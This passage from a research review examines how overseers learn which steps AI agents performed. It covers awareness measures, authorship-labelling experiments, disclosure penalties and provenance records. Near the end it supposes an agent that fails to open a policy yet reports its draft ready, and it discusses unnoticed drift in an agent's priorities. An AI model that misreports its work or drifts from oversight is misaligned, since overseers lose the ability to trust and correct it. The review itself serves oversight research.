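Each question should concern something the overseer needs to know. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026) asked four software engineers about work they had just done with an AI coding assistant and checked their answers against the files. Three remembered the first file the assistant had created, and two remembered the name of the folder. None knew how many functions the program had, but an engineer could review a program well without knowing that. Likewise, if the manager would check the repair cost the same way whoever entered it, a wrong answer about who entered it is little evidence of the quality of the review.

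The National Academies committee suggested that research on people's awareness of AI systems also cover topics such as the system's goals, its confidence and the validity of its data. A question about data validity would suit the insurance example, because the AI may have correctly read an invoice that was out of date.

### Scoring 40 answers

Suppose a manager has said of 40 steps whether a person or an AI did each one. These numbers are invented:

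| | Manager says "AI" | Manager says "human" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI did the step | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| A person did the step | 4 | 12 | 16 |

The manager is right about 12 + 12 = 24 of the 40 steps, or 60%. Someone who answered "AI" every time without looking would be right equally often, so the accuracy figure doesn't show that the manager has some ability to tell which steps an AI performed.

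Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates that ability from a general leaning towards one answer. The *hit rate* is the share of AI steps that the manager calls "AI", or 12/24 = 0.50. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of human steps that the manager calls "AI", or 4/16 = 0.25. The function *z* converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve, with 0.50 at zero. The ability to discriminate, *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two positions:

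*d′ = z(0.50) − z(0.25) = 0 − (−0.67) = 0.67*

The leaning, *c*, depends on their average:

*c = −½ × [z(0.50) + z(0.25)] = −½ × (0 − 0.67) = 0.34*

A *d′* of zero would mean that the manager could not tell AI steps from human ones at all. A positive *c* means a bias towards "human". For someone who always says "AI", both rates are 1, so there is no discrimination. (Since *z* is infinite at 1, researchers adjust such rates slightly before calculating.)

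The manager's bias and low *d′* need different remedies. Telling the manager that AI performs most of the steps might remove the bias. But if *d′* stayed at 0.67, accuracy would rise only from 60% to about 65%, even with the best possible leaning for this mix of steps. Raising *d′* requires information about individual steps.

With only 40 answers, the 95% confidence interval for this *d′* runs from about −0.16 to 1.51, so the manager might have no ability to tell the difference. With 160 answers at the same rates, the interval would narrow to about 0.26 to 1.09, provided the answers were independent. They might not be, because one belief about a claim can determine the answers about all its steps.

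The manager should also be able to answer "don't know", or at least to say how confident each answer is. Otherwise the scores cannot distinguish uncertainty from mode confusion, because a wrong guess is scored the same as a confident mistake. The confident mistake is more dangerous, because an unsure manager has a reason to check the log.

### When the question gives the answer away

If a researcher had asked Neals whether an AI had done any of the research for the CorMedix draft, he would have realized that this was possible and might well have gone to ask the intern. Sarter and Woods worried that questions remind people of facts they already know, but an overseer may learn something new from this one. After the first freeze, the researcher is no longer studying someone who assumes a human did the work.

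Neutral questions reduce the problem. "How was this figure produced?" does not mention AI, whereas even the phrase "who or what", used above, hints at it. A manager who replies that "the claims team worked it out from the invoice" reveals a belief about who did it. The researcher can place the question among others about dates, departments and amounts so that it does not stand out. However, open answers are hard to score, because a manager who does not mention AI may be unaware of it or may think it too ordinary to mention.

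Another remedy is to have one group review claims with freezes and questions while a similar group reviews the same claims without them. If the first group catches more fabricated invoices, the questions have probably changed how people work. Researchers can also ask each person only once and vary when they ask, but this takes many more participants. An experiment would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of people who catch one planted error.

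The researcher can instead save every question until the end. This leaves the review undisturbed, but people may have forgotten what they believed, or may revise it once they know how the task turned out. An early question about AI would affect the later answers, so it is safer to begin with the open question and mention AI last. This works only once per person, because a participant who has heard the question about AI will expect it next time.

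The best remedy depends on what the overseer already knows. For people who may have no idea that AI is involved, the soundest design seems to be a single set of questions at the end, plus a group that gets no questions. Repeated freezes make more sense for people like the insurance manager, who knows that the company uses AI and only needs to work out which steps it did. They learn much less from the question, though it may still make them more attentive. In both cases, some of the work should be entirely human. Otherwise the researcher cannot count false alarms, and a participant who suspects every step will look perceptive.

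### The nearest studies of people overseeing AI agents

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used SAGAT or SPAM to test what people overseeing a pipeline of AI agents know about its earlier steps. The closest studies measure something else or look at a different kind of task.

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* used a method that comes close to measuring whether people know what an AI did earlier. Its researchers recorded what share of the targets the person and the agent had each identified, so they had the data to test whether participants knew who had done what. But the awareness questions they describe were about the two players' locations and remaining health.

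In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people built websites with coding agents and then answered questions about the code. The questions tested whether they understood the program, which a person can do without knowing who wrote which part. Before the task, participants took a 12-question quiz on web programming, which let the researchers account for what they already knew. Such a quiz would be worth copying, because an insurance manager who knows a lot about chatbots could guess which errors are likely without having noticed anything about the claim. It would help separate what the manager already knew from what they noticed.

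*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 developers who each supervised several coding agents at once. The developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and reported better situational awareness when they had a dashboard that showed what every agent was doing. They did not report significantly more control, or more success in redirecting the agents. They rated their own awareness, so that result has some of the same weaknesses as SART. They also knew that agents were doing the work, like the participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study.

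### Awareness without control

An overseer could answer every question in the set correctly and still not be in control. In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument against relying on shared situation awareness, in which team members have the same picture of the facts they all need. The theory of team situation awareness assumes that a shared picture supports coordinated action and that people correct it as they work together. Lou and colleagues think these assumptions can fail with AI agents that revise their own plans and priorities.

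They argue that a person who sees a series of sensible results may conclude that oversight is working, even though the way the agent chooses its actions has changed without their noticing. Nothing in the results prompts them to correct the agent. The agent may also revise its plans faster than a person can follow, and its early choices can limit what is possible later. They call this "oversight decoupling" and distinguish between seeing an agent's outcomes and seeing the policy that produces them.

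Suppose an update makes the insurance office's agent give more weight to settling claims quickly and less to signs of fraud. The manager knows that the agent proposed the amount, that a colleague checked the arithmetic and that approval will send the money tonight, all of which matches the agent's records. But the manager cannot learn from any of this that the agent now lets through claims it would have flagged a month ago.

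The paper is a theoretical commentary with no experiment, so it cannot show how often this happens. Part of the problem is also which questions researchers ask. A researcher could ask the manager what has changed in how the agent decides, and Lou and colleagues themselves keep the three levels of awareness and want to extend them. Finding the correct answer is difficult. A log records what the agent did, but the researcher might have to give the old and new versions of the agent the same claims to discover that their priorities differ.

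Lou and colleagues also propose measuring whether the person and the AI expect the same future and rank their goals in the same way. This could reveal a disagreement, but agreement would not show that the person knows about the AI's earlier steps, just as it did not on the Royal Majesty.

A manager may understand exactly what the agent is doing and still have no way to stop a payment, and more questions would not solve that. Lou and colleagues recommend checkpoints where an agent needs fresh permission, for example before it goes beyond its original task, commits resources irreversibly or hands work to another system. *ParallelPilot* offers limited support for treating awareness and control separately, although with only 16 participants it could easily have missed an improvement in control. A direct test would be to plant a faulty claim and see whether the manager can stop the payment before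 the money leaves.

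## Experiments that hide or reveal an AI's authorship

Several teams have given people a single flawed piece of work rather than a whole pipeline, such as a short program or a page of translation, and varied what they said about who had made it. If knowing that an AI did the work helps overseers, people who are told the truth should find more of the errors. In one experiment, programmers who were told the truth did find more. In another, however, translators who thought a person had written a machine's text improved it the most.

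### Programmers repairing Copilot's code

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people, most of them students, to check and repair three small Java programs. The researchers had chosen prompts that led Copilot to write 12 bugs of different kinds into the programs, and every participant faced the same bugs. They told 14 participants that Copilot had written the code and did not tell the other 14 where it came from.

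When asked in interviews afterwards, 11 of the 14 uninformed participants said they had not realised that a language model wrote the code. This is surprising because Copilot was running in the same editor and everyone was free to use it for the repairs. The code also contained mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. One program gave lions feathers, and another had the answers to the sample problems typed into it. A participant recalled having "thought there would be some special meanings" in those numbers. The true figure may be higher than 11, since a question that mentions a language model makes it easy for participants to say they suspected it all along.

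The informed group fixed 57.7% of the 12 bugs and the uninformed group 44.6% (p = 0.0417). The informed participants did better on eight bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. They also worked harder, rating their own effort about 14% higher and, according to the eye tracker, spending about 23% more time with their eyes fixed on particular pieces of text.

This is the most direct evidence here that overseers miss errors when they do not know about an AI step, but it is limited. If the test compared the averages of two separate groups of 14 people, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 0.5 to 26 percentage points. Twenty of the 28 participants had never used Copilot before, and Copilot was then much weaker than today's coding agents.

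It is also unclear why the informed group did better. Tang and colleagues suggest that its members paid more attention to the comments in the code, which contained the prompts Copilot had worked from. The eye-tracking evidence for this is confusing, because the ratio they label as time on code divided by time on comments was higher in the informed group, which would mean the opposite. Either the label or the conclusion is backwards, and the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.093). The mention of Copilot may instead have simply reminded people to use it. The informed group used it about 11 times per task and the uninformed group about six, again with p = 0.093. In that case, being told about Copilot may have helped people repair faults more than find them.

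All the code under repair came from Copilot and had bugs, so extra suspicion could only help. In an office, reviewers would also suspect some sound work and waste time checking it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to operating such systems, treats the experiment as strong evidence for labelling AI-written code, but adds that participants still had to find the bugs themselves.

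### Translators who believed the wrong thing

Translators distinguish revision, which means improving a person's translation, from post-editing, which means correcting a machine's. In an experiment published in 2020, Joke Daems and Lieve Macken asked professional translators to revise or post-edit Dutch translations of English texts. They deliberately gave machine output to some of those asked to revise, and a person's work to some of those asked to post-edit.

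*Does the perceived source of a translation (NMT vs. HT) impact student revision quality...?* (Li and Daems, 2025) describes an experiment in which translators changed a machine's text most when they thought a person had written it, and those changes also improved the quality most. (NMT is neural machine translation, and HT is human translation.) The experiment appears in the book *Translation Revision and Post-editing*. In a review of the book, Sánchez Ramos (2022) notes that people in both roles also made unnecessary changes that were a matter of taste.

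Telling the overseers the truth here would have made them less useful. One likely reason is that the term "post-editing" describes a particular job as well as indicating that a machine produced the translation. Li and Daems cite a study of literary translation in which post-editors mostly fixed the machine's errors, while later revisers worked on style and coherence. A translator who is asked to post-edit may therefore take it as an instruction to do less.

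Scansani, Bernardini and colleagues (2019), in *Do translator trainees trust machine translation?*, gave 47 master's students at the University of Bologna the same machine translation of two university course descriptions, in which half of the 60 segments needed correction. They told 23 students that a machine had translated the text and the other 24 that a person had. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they changed or how fast they worked.

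Two sentences show why the amount of editing is a poor measure of review. Students who believed a human had translated the text made more useful corrections in one and more needless changes in the other. The first sentence contained two errors, and 14 of the 24 students who believed the translator was human corrected both, compared with 8 of the 23 who knew it was a machine. The second needed only one extra word, but 54% of the "human" group also made other edits throughout the sentence, while 4.8% of the "machine" group made unnecessary edits. Neither sentence is strong evidence, because Scansani and colleagues chose sentences that the two groups had edited most differently. Even without that selection, chance alone would produce a gap like the one in the first sentence about one time in ten.

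Li and Daems took a different approach with 16 Chinese master's students. They told the students nothing about the source. Each student received one translation by a person and one by the program DeepL, guessed who had made each one, and then revised both. One text was a news item and the other a literary essay. The researchers arranged for every version to contain eight errors, and gave serious errors twice the weight of minor ones. They scored the revisions as follows:

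*revision quality = (weight of errors corrected − weight of errors introduced) ÷ total weight of errors*

The total weight was 14. A student who corrected errors worth 5 and introduced one worth 1 would score (5 − 1) ÷ 14 = 0.29, and a perfect revision would score 1.

| Text and actual translator | Students who thought a person did it | Their average score | Students who thought a machine did it | Their average score |
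|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, machine | 1 | 0.29 | 7 | 0.20 |
| News, person | 4 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.04 |
| Literary, machine | 2 | 0.29 | 6 | 0.30 |
| Literary, person | 8 | 0.01 | 0 | – |

Li and Daems conclude that the students revised best when they believed a person had translated the news or a machine had translated the literature. The explanation they suggest is that people look harder at whatever they distrust. For example, students may worry that a human translator will slant the news and that a machine will miss the point of an essay.

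The table gives this idea little support, though it is plausible. The first row compares seven students with one, and the scores in the third row are nearly equal. Only the human-translated news shows a sizeable gap, with four students on each side. The students also formed these beliefs themselves from reading the text. A careful reader may be better at both recognising a person's work and correcting it, in which case the belief did not cause the better score.

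### Accepting a change and editing an abstract

Many reviewers accept or reject work without repairing it. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) studied this kind of decision with 385 participants, who reviewed a set of code changes and decided whether to accept a proposed revision. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex, whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI, and whether the revision was correct. Participants accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, and the effect of complexity did not depend on the label.

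This result contradicts the Copilot experiment less than it seems to. If each participant made one decision, half of them saw each label, and half of those faced an incorrect revision, then about 96 people saw an incorrect revision with each label. With groups of that size, a difference must be about 20 percentage points for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They would probably miss a difference of 13 points, the size Tang and colleagues found. This experiment is therefore good evidence against a very large effect of labels on this kind of decision, but a moderate effect remains possible.

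Reviewers say they are more demanding than this. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, a survey by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), 61.1% said they wanted more evidence before approving AI-written changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes without an explanation, even when automated tests had passed. People may not apply these standards when a particular revision looks right.

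In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 people with a background in computer science to improve research paper abstracts, and excluded three from the analysis because their responses were malformed. Some participants received the original abstracts of published papers, and others received versions that GPT-4o had written from extracts of the same papers. Half of the experimental conditions revealed the source. Each participant edited three abstracts and could earn a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted a randomly chosen one. The researchers disabled copying in the editor to stop participants from using a chatbot to do the task.

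When participants did not know who had written the abstracts, they edited the human ones more than the AI ones, which they found more readable. When they did know, the amounts of editing converged, mainly because participants changed the human abstracts less. Knowing that an AI had written an abstract made little difference to how much they edited it.

Only the "human" label changed behaviour in this experiment, by making people more deferential. Hazra and colleagues describe this as a social adjustment. If the same thing happens in review, falsely assuring people that a human wrote something could itself do harm. Area chairs received 795 peer reviews from reviewers who had broken a promise not to use AI, and they might have questioned those reviews more if nobody had promised anything.

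The experiment counted edits and acceptances, so it cannot show whether the participants became worse at finding mistakes. An accepted abstract can read well and still misreport a result. The reviewers, who did not know the sources, accepted human and AI abstracts at similar rates, but their decisions correlated with the number of edits. Careful style edits improved an AI abstract's chances of acceptance when its editor knew the source.

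### What readers think of an author who used AI

Disclosure can also change what people think of the author. Schilke and Reimann tested this in 13 preregistered experiments, with tasks ranging from analytics to creative writing. According to the summary in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), people trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not, even when the AI had only proofread. The loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology but did not disappear. Schilke and Reimann also argue that a person who discloses AI help earns less trust than an AI agent doing the same task alone, because shared authorship makes it unclear who was in charge.

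Gai and colleagues studied code review in a large Chinese technology company. Participants rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations. The average rating for an AI-assisted engineer would fall at about the 38th percentile of ratings for engineers who had not used AI. Almost all of this penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI tools themselves. It was 0.46 standard deviations among them and 0.02 among adopters.

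The penalty may not vanish as everyone adopts AI. The two groups chose whether to adopt it, and people who think poorly of AI-assisted work have a reason not to. Someone who starts using a coding agent because an employer insists may still think poorly of such work.

An older experiment by Huang and colleagues used brain imaging and eye tracking with 37 students. Each code change carried a label naming a man, a woman or a machine as its author. Participants accepted the "machine" changes less often, though Rahman and colleagues describe the association as small. The machine was an automatic repair tool from before the era of language models. Hazra and colleagues cite work by Fiedler and Döpke on German theses, in which evaluators preferred texts labeled "human" to identical texts labeled "AI", even when the labels were false.

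A lower rating for AI-assisted work is not always a sign of prejudice. A reader with time to judge two identical texts fully should give them the same mark. But a program written largely by an AI is weaker evidence of its author's ability, so a reader can reasonably think less of the author's skill without thinking less of the code. It is harder to judge whether lower trust is reasonable, because an author who admits to using AI gives readers a reason to doubt the work but also a reason to believe the author. In these experiments, the doubt evidently had the stronger effect.

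### The Microsoft experiment

Butler and colleagues tested whether the penalty would persist among people who use AI every day. Between October and November 2025, 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed the same four pieces of code. For each piece, they saw the author's job title, either entry-level or "Principal", and read in the accompanying message whether the author had used AI. The researchers assigned these descriptions at random, so any difference in the ratings had to come from the descriptions and not the code.

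The AI statement had no detectable effect on ratings of the code, the author's competence or the author's diligence. For competence, the standardised difference was −0.07, and the confidence interval excluded a penalty as large as the one Gai and colleagues found. But the same engineers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when they thought a junior colleague had written it. The null result for AI is therefore harder to attribute to ratings that were too crude to register a bias.

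Nearly all the participants (97.8%) used AI to write code at least occasionally. Butler and colleagues think this familiarity is the most likely reason they found no penalty, and it fits the findings on adopters in the Chinese company. They also point out that their statement described a person using a tool, so a human was still accountable, whereas the machine in the study by Huang and colleagues had supposedly worked alone. If familiarity removes the penalty, engineers should also judge work fairly when it comes from a coding agent with little supervision, but they may not if human accountability is what matters.

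Another possible explanation is that many participants may not have read the statement. It was part of a short message with no highlighting, and the researchers did not ask people whether they had noticed it. Some clearly had, because reviewers spontaneously mentioned AI in 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on "AI" code, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest. The great majority did not mention AI, and nobody knows how many of them had seen the statement.

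This limits what the null result can show. If half of the reviewers noticed the statement and their true penalty was −0.31, the average across all reviewers would be about −0.16. The experiment could not rule this out, because the confidence interval extends to roughly −0.27 on the same scale. It shows that this form of disclosure was harmless to authors at Microsoft, but it is weaker evidence that engineers who know about AI use do not hold it against anyone.

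### How a penalty encourages concealment

A penalty for disclosure gives authors a reason to say nothing. Consider someone who has used a chatbot and cares only about their own standing. Let *p* be what they expect to lose by disclosing, *q* the chance that somebody finds out if they don't, and *k* what they would lose in that case. Concealment pays when:

*p > q × k*

Three of the 14 uninformed programmers in the Copilot experiment realised that a model had written the code. An author who faced that chance of discovery would be better off disclosing only if the penalty for getting caught were more than about five times the penalty for disclosing. The real chance is probably lower, since a reviewer who suspects AI use often cannot prove it and may not ask.

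An employer can change any of the three quantities. Random audits raise *q*, and dismissals raise *k*. A ban raises *p*, because an author who discloses also admits to breaking a rule. The New Jersey intern worked under such a ban. Neals did not report why the intern stayed silent, but speaking up would plainly have been risky.

If readers mark down an author who only had a chatbot correct the punctuation, people who used AI lightly have little reason to mention it, and some will decide that their use was too trivial to count. Requiring only a yes or no answer to "Did you use AI?" makes them more likely to stay silent, because they can't distinguish themselves from someone who generated the whole text.

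Authors may also be most likely to hide AI use from the reviewers whom disclosure would help most. In the Chinese company, the reviewers who marked authors down were those who did not use AI, which gives authors the strongest motive to hide it from them. These reviewers presumably also knew least about how AI-written code tends to fail. Experienced users of coding agents are more likely to be told, though they might have guessed anyway.

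When some authors hide their use of AI, they also harm authors who wrote every word themselves, because leaving off the AI label no longer shows that an author didn't use AI.

All of this assumes that people respond to the incentive, which none of these experiments tested. The researchers decided who would appear to have used AI, so no author had to choose whether to admit it. The Microsoft engineers said they were very comfortable telling others that they used AI to write code, averaging 6.17 on a seven-point scale. One would expect that in a company without a penalty, but the result comes from only one company, and people who say they are comfortable in a survey may still leave AI out of a document used to decide their promotion.

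### Why the results conflict

Differences in design explain some of the conflict between the experiments' results. The experiments did not all compare an "AI" label with the same thing, and only some could show whether people found errors.

| Experiment | What people heard when they did not hear "AI" | What the researchers measured | Known errors to find? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Nothing | Bugs fixed, effort, eye movements | Yes |
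| Daems and Macken | That a person translated it | Changes and their quality | Yes |
| Scansani and colleagues | That a person translated it | Amount of editing, speed | Yes, but counted only in examples |
| *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* | That a person proposed it | Correct and incorrect revisions accepted | Yes |
| Hazra and colleagues | Nothing, or that a person wrote it | Amount of editing, acceptance | No |
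| Butler and colleagues | That the author did not use AI | Ratings, number of comments | Yes, but not counted |

The last row matters most for interpreting the disclosure literature. Butler and colleagues put eight bugs into three of their four pieces of code, but they measured opinions of the code and its author, a hiring recommendation and the number of comments. These outcomes don't show whether reviewers found the bugs, since a reviewer can comment on variable names and miss a bug. The null result at Microsoft is therefore not evidence against the gain that Tang and colleagues found. Nor do the penalties found elsewhere show that suspicious reviewers catch more errors, because a reviewer who thinks less of an author may read the work closely or may just give it a low mark.

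The results of the experiments that did concern errors still conflict. Chance could explain much of the difference, since one study had only 14 people per group and another had 16 in total. The rest probably depends on what the label led people to do.

Knowing the author helps a reviewer only if it leads to a check that suits the errors in the work, as in the earlier example with slips and fabrications. Some participants in the Copilot experiment could name such a check. One said they would concentrate on the logic of AI-written code and worry less about blocks of similar lines, which a model tends to get "either all correct or all incorrect". Participants also had 20 minutes per program and could run the code, so they could test their suspicions. The 385 reviewers had to judge a proposed revision, and complex code made them accept more bad ones. Learning who wrote a revision does not make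 the code easier to follow for someone who cannot work out whether it is right.

A label may also change where people look without improving the outcome. Tang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which automatic tools had produced every patch, but some were labeled "human". Participants scanned the patches differently depending on the label. Because the labels didn't reflect a real difference between the patches, scanning them differently was no help in itself.

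Expectations explain why the same label can have opposite effects. Every student in the Bologna experiment considered machine translation useful or very useful, so they had little reason to take "machine" as a warning. Professional translators may have taken it to mean a lighter kind of editing. Many of the programmers were new to Copilot, and their introduction to it was code that wrongly gave lions feathers. If this account is right, an "AI" label should improve review when people expect AI to make errors they know how to check for, and have no effect or do some harm when they take it to mean that the work is routine.

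Researchers could test that prediction by asking participants beforehand which errors they expect from a person and from an AI, then checking whether the label helps those whose expectations match the planted errors. In most of the experiments here, participants were asked such questions only after they had seen the mistakes, if at all. Nobody has yet run this test, and the explanation fits the existing results partly because it was devised to explain them.

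### Pipelines with more than one step

In each of these experiments, a participant directly checked one piece of work. None used a pipeline in which several AI agents and people had acted in turn, where an overseer is most likely to lose track of which steps an AI performed. The findings may not carry over to such pipelines, which differ from the experiments in more than the number of steps.

Later steps in a pipeline can remove the signs of an AI error. The programmers at least saw Copilot's output unaltered. But if an AI invented a figure and a colleague then rewrote the paragraph around it, the reviewer would see a person's prose with a false number in it. A label on the final document naming the colleague would be accurate but would direct the reviewer's attention away from the problem.

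None of the experiments varied whether participants thought a colleague had already reviewed the code or translation. That belief could matter more than authorship, and it could also change the effect of an "AI" label.

The 2024 gain came from people who were told once, at the start of a two-hour session, that they were dealing with Copilot, so it also cannot show what happens to a reviewer who sees the same label 50 times a day. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that constant exposure may tire reviewers, and that the label may stop standing out in a codebase where nearly every change carries it.

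An experiment on the insurance office described earlier could cover much of this. An employee or an AI would enter the repair cost, and a second employee, a second AI or nobody would check it. Managers would then approve or stop the payment. One group of managers would learn nothing about the steps, another would learn only that the office uses AI, and a third would see who or what performed each step. The researchers would plant typical human errors in some claims and typical AI errors in others, leave many claims without errors, and count both the incorrect payments that managers stopped and the correct ones they held up.

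If each manager met a single planted error, such a study would need about 225 managers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain like the one in the Copilot experiment, from 44.6% to 57.7%. Giving each manager several errors would reduce the number of managers needed, but each error a manager discovers makes the next one less surprising.

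## Records that show which steps an AI took

An insurance office can show its managers who or what performed each step of a claim only if something recorded those steps as they happened. Programmers, media companies, scientists and security engineers have each developed such records for their own purposes, so every kind leaves out something needed by a manager who has two minutes to approve a payment.

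### Commit tags that name an AI

Programmers usually save their work in Git, a system that stores a project's history as a series of commits. Each commit holds a snapshot of the files, the names of an author and a committer, and a message, which can end with fixed-format lines called tags. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a tag that names Claude as a co-author. The Linux kernel project asks contributors to name any AI assistant in an "Assisted-by" tag. It also forbids AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" tag, which contributors use to certify that they have the right to submit the code. A kernel commit can show that an AI helped and which person is responsible for the result.

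Git calculates each commit's identifier from its contents, including the message, so nobody can later remove a tag from the message without changing the identifier. But nothing makes a developer include the tag, and Ghaleb points out in *AgenTag* (2026) that one configuration line is enough to remove it. The people who compiled his data found Claude Code's pull requests by searching for its tag, so the fact that all 458 carried it doesn't show how often Claude Code's work is disclosed. Any pull request without the tag would have been left out or listed as human.

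A tag applies to the whole commit, so it does not show which lines the AI wrote. It can also disappear when a maintainer combines several commits into one and writes a new message.

### Signed metadata in the file

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a specification for records stored inside a file. A program that supports it attaches a "manifest" listing what the program did. Under version 2 of the specification, the first entry in the list records whether the program created the content or opened an existing file. For new content, the entry also gives the type of source, and one standard type is media generated by a trained algorithm.

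The program then computes a hash of the content, a short code that changes if the content does, and signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone who receives the file can recompute the hash and check the signature. If a second program edits the file, it can add its own manifest and keep the earlier one, so the file can carry a record of each edit.

A valid signature shows which key signed the manifest and that nobody has altered the file since, but the manifest may still be incomplete. If someone pastes a chatbot's answer into a word processor, the word processor can sign an accurate list of its own actions that omits the chatbot. Many programs also drop the manifest when they save or convert a file, so a missing manifest is no evidence that a person did the work.

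Ordinary text is the hardest kind of AI output to mark. The voluntary Code of Practice that the European Commission (2026) published in June asks AI companies to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. They can do this for text in a PDF or Word file, but text in a chat or on a web page has nowhere to store metadata, so the Code accepts a watermark alone. A text watermark is usually a statistical pattern in the choice of words. The Code doesn't require one below 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, because current methods are too unreliable on such short passages. An AI summary could therefore arrive in a Word file with a full signed record, all of which is lost when a colleague copies one paragraph into an email.

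### Provenance graphs

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium published PROV, a general standard for describing where things came from. A PROV record is a graph that links entities, activities and agents. An *entity* is a thing, such as one version of a document. An *activity* is something that happens to entities, such as editing. An *agent* is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity.

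Suppose an AI drafts a letter about a car repair claim, and an employee edits it. In a slightly simplified form of PROV's notation, the record could look like this:

```
wasGeneratedBy(letter-v1, drafting, 10:02)
wasAssociatedWith(drafting, letter-agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(letter-agent, Osei, drafting)
used(editing, letter-v1)
wasGeneratedBy(letter-v2, editing, 10:15)
wasAssociatedWith(editing, Osei)
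used(checking-repair-cost, letter-v2)
wasAssociatedWith(checking-repair-cost, Brandt)
```

The first three lines mean that an AI agent drafted the letter at 10:02 on behalf of Osei, a claims handler. Osei edited the draft, producing a second version at 10:15. The last two lines mean that a colleague, Brandt, checked the repair cost in the second version.

The record ties Brandt's check to one version of the letter. If an AI later shortens the letter, the graph gains a third version with no check attached, so a manager about to send that version can see that nobody has checked it. A box marked "reviewed" might stay ticked after the change. PROV has no built-in term for a check, so the office has to define its own. If it had called the activity "checking" without saying what Brandt checked, readers might assume she had verified the whole letter.

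PROV treats the AI's drafting as a single activity. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard for scientific workflows that use AI agents. It separates each call to a model from each use of a tool, and it records the prompt, the model and the response. If the letter gave the wrong repair cost, an investigator could work out whether the agent had read the wrong figure or misreported the right one.

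These graphs are usually stored in a database, separate from the document, so someone who receives the letter by email gets none of this history unless the office also sends a link or a summary. The graph also has gaps wherever people use a program that does not write to it.

### Execution traces

A trace is a log of one run of a program. It consists of "spans", each recording when an operation began and ended and which operation started it. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for traces, includes conventions for AI agents, with separate spans for calling a model, running a tool and invoking another agent. The trace for the letter might show that the agent read the invoice, failed to open the insurance policy, and called the model again to write the draft.

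Traces cover the AI's work in more detail than the other records here, but engineers designed them for finding faults in software. Engineers may keep traces of only a sample of runs and delete those after a few weeks to save space. They often leave out the text of prompts and answers to protect privacy. The trace would normally end when the agent finished its draft, so it would not include Osei's edits or Brandt's check.

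### Credentials that name both the user and the agent

All these records depend on knowing who or what acted. When an agent uses an engineer's permissions, as at Amazon, its actions look just like the engineer's. The remedy is to give the agent its own identity and a credential that shows whom it is acting for.

OAuth, the standard behind many "allow this app to access your account" screens, already has a way to do this. Its 2020 Token Exchange extension supports delegation, in which the agent presents a token, or digital pass, with a "subject" field for the user and an "actor" field for the agent. The system that receives the token can then record "letter-agent, for Osei" instead of just "Osei". The extension distinguishes this from impersonation, in which the token names only the user.

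The office can also give Osei and the agent different powers, such as letting Osei approve a payment but the agent only propose one. If the agent passes work to a second agent, the new token can list both agents. The standard treats the earlier agent as background information, and the receiving system may consider only the user and the current agent when it decides whether to allow a request.

A delegated token shows that Osei allowed the agent to act for her, but not that she asked for this particular letter or read it. If she lets an agent work in a browser where she has already logged in, the system will attribute everything the agent does to her.

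### How the records compare

The table shows what someone who has to approve the work can learn from each kind of record, provided the people and programs involved created the record properly.

| Record | Did an AI act? | At which step? | Under whose authority? | Who checked the work? | Does it survive copying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit tag | Yes, if someone kept the tag | The commit, but not the lines | Only indirectly, through the committer's name | Only if the project also uses tags for reviewers | With the project's history, but not with pasted code |
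| C2PA metadata | Yes, if the AI program wrote a manifest | Each action by a program that supports C2PA | Usually not, since the signature often belongs to a software company | No | With the file, unless a program strips it, but not with pasted text |
| PROV or PROV-AGENT graph | Yes | Yes, with more detail in PROV-AGENT | Yes | Yes, if the office defines and records checks | No, unless the document carries a link |
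| Execution trace | Yes | Yes, in the most detail | Only if it includes the user's identity | Rarely, because most human work happens elsewhere | No |
| Delegated credential | Yes, if the agent has its own identity | Each request to a system | Yes | No | No, it remains in the system's log |

The graph is the only record an office could use by itself to answer the first four questions, but it is not passed along with the document. To answer all five, the office would have to combine records. It could, for example, use delegated credentials to identify the agent, record the steps and checks in a graph, and put a signed summary in the file.

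### Why the agent should not write the record

An agent's own report of what it did may leave out exactly what the manager needs to know. Agents can already write fluent reports at the end of a task. Asking for one would take less work than keeping a trace, and the manager would find it much easier to read.

For instance, the letter-writing agent could fail to open the insurance policy, draft the letter anyway and report that the draft was ready. The manager would have no reason to suspect that the agent had never seen the policy. A trace written by the software that runs the agent would record the failed attempt, whether or not the agent mentioned it.

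GitHub contains both records made by the platform and records written by the agent. In Ghaleb's data, the coding agents Copilot and Devin opened pull requests under their own accounts, which showed their involvement regardless of what they wrote. Claude Code's involvement could be traced only through the tag it added to its own commits. A separate log is useful even if agents rarely leave things out, because an omission is hard to notice without something to compare the agent's report with. For the same reason, the agent should not have permission to edit or delete the log.

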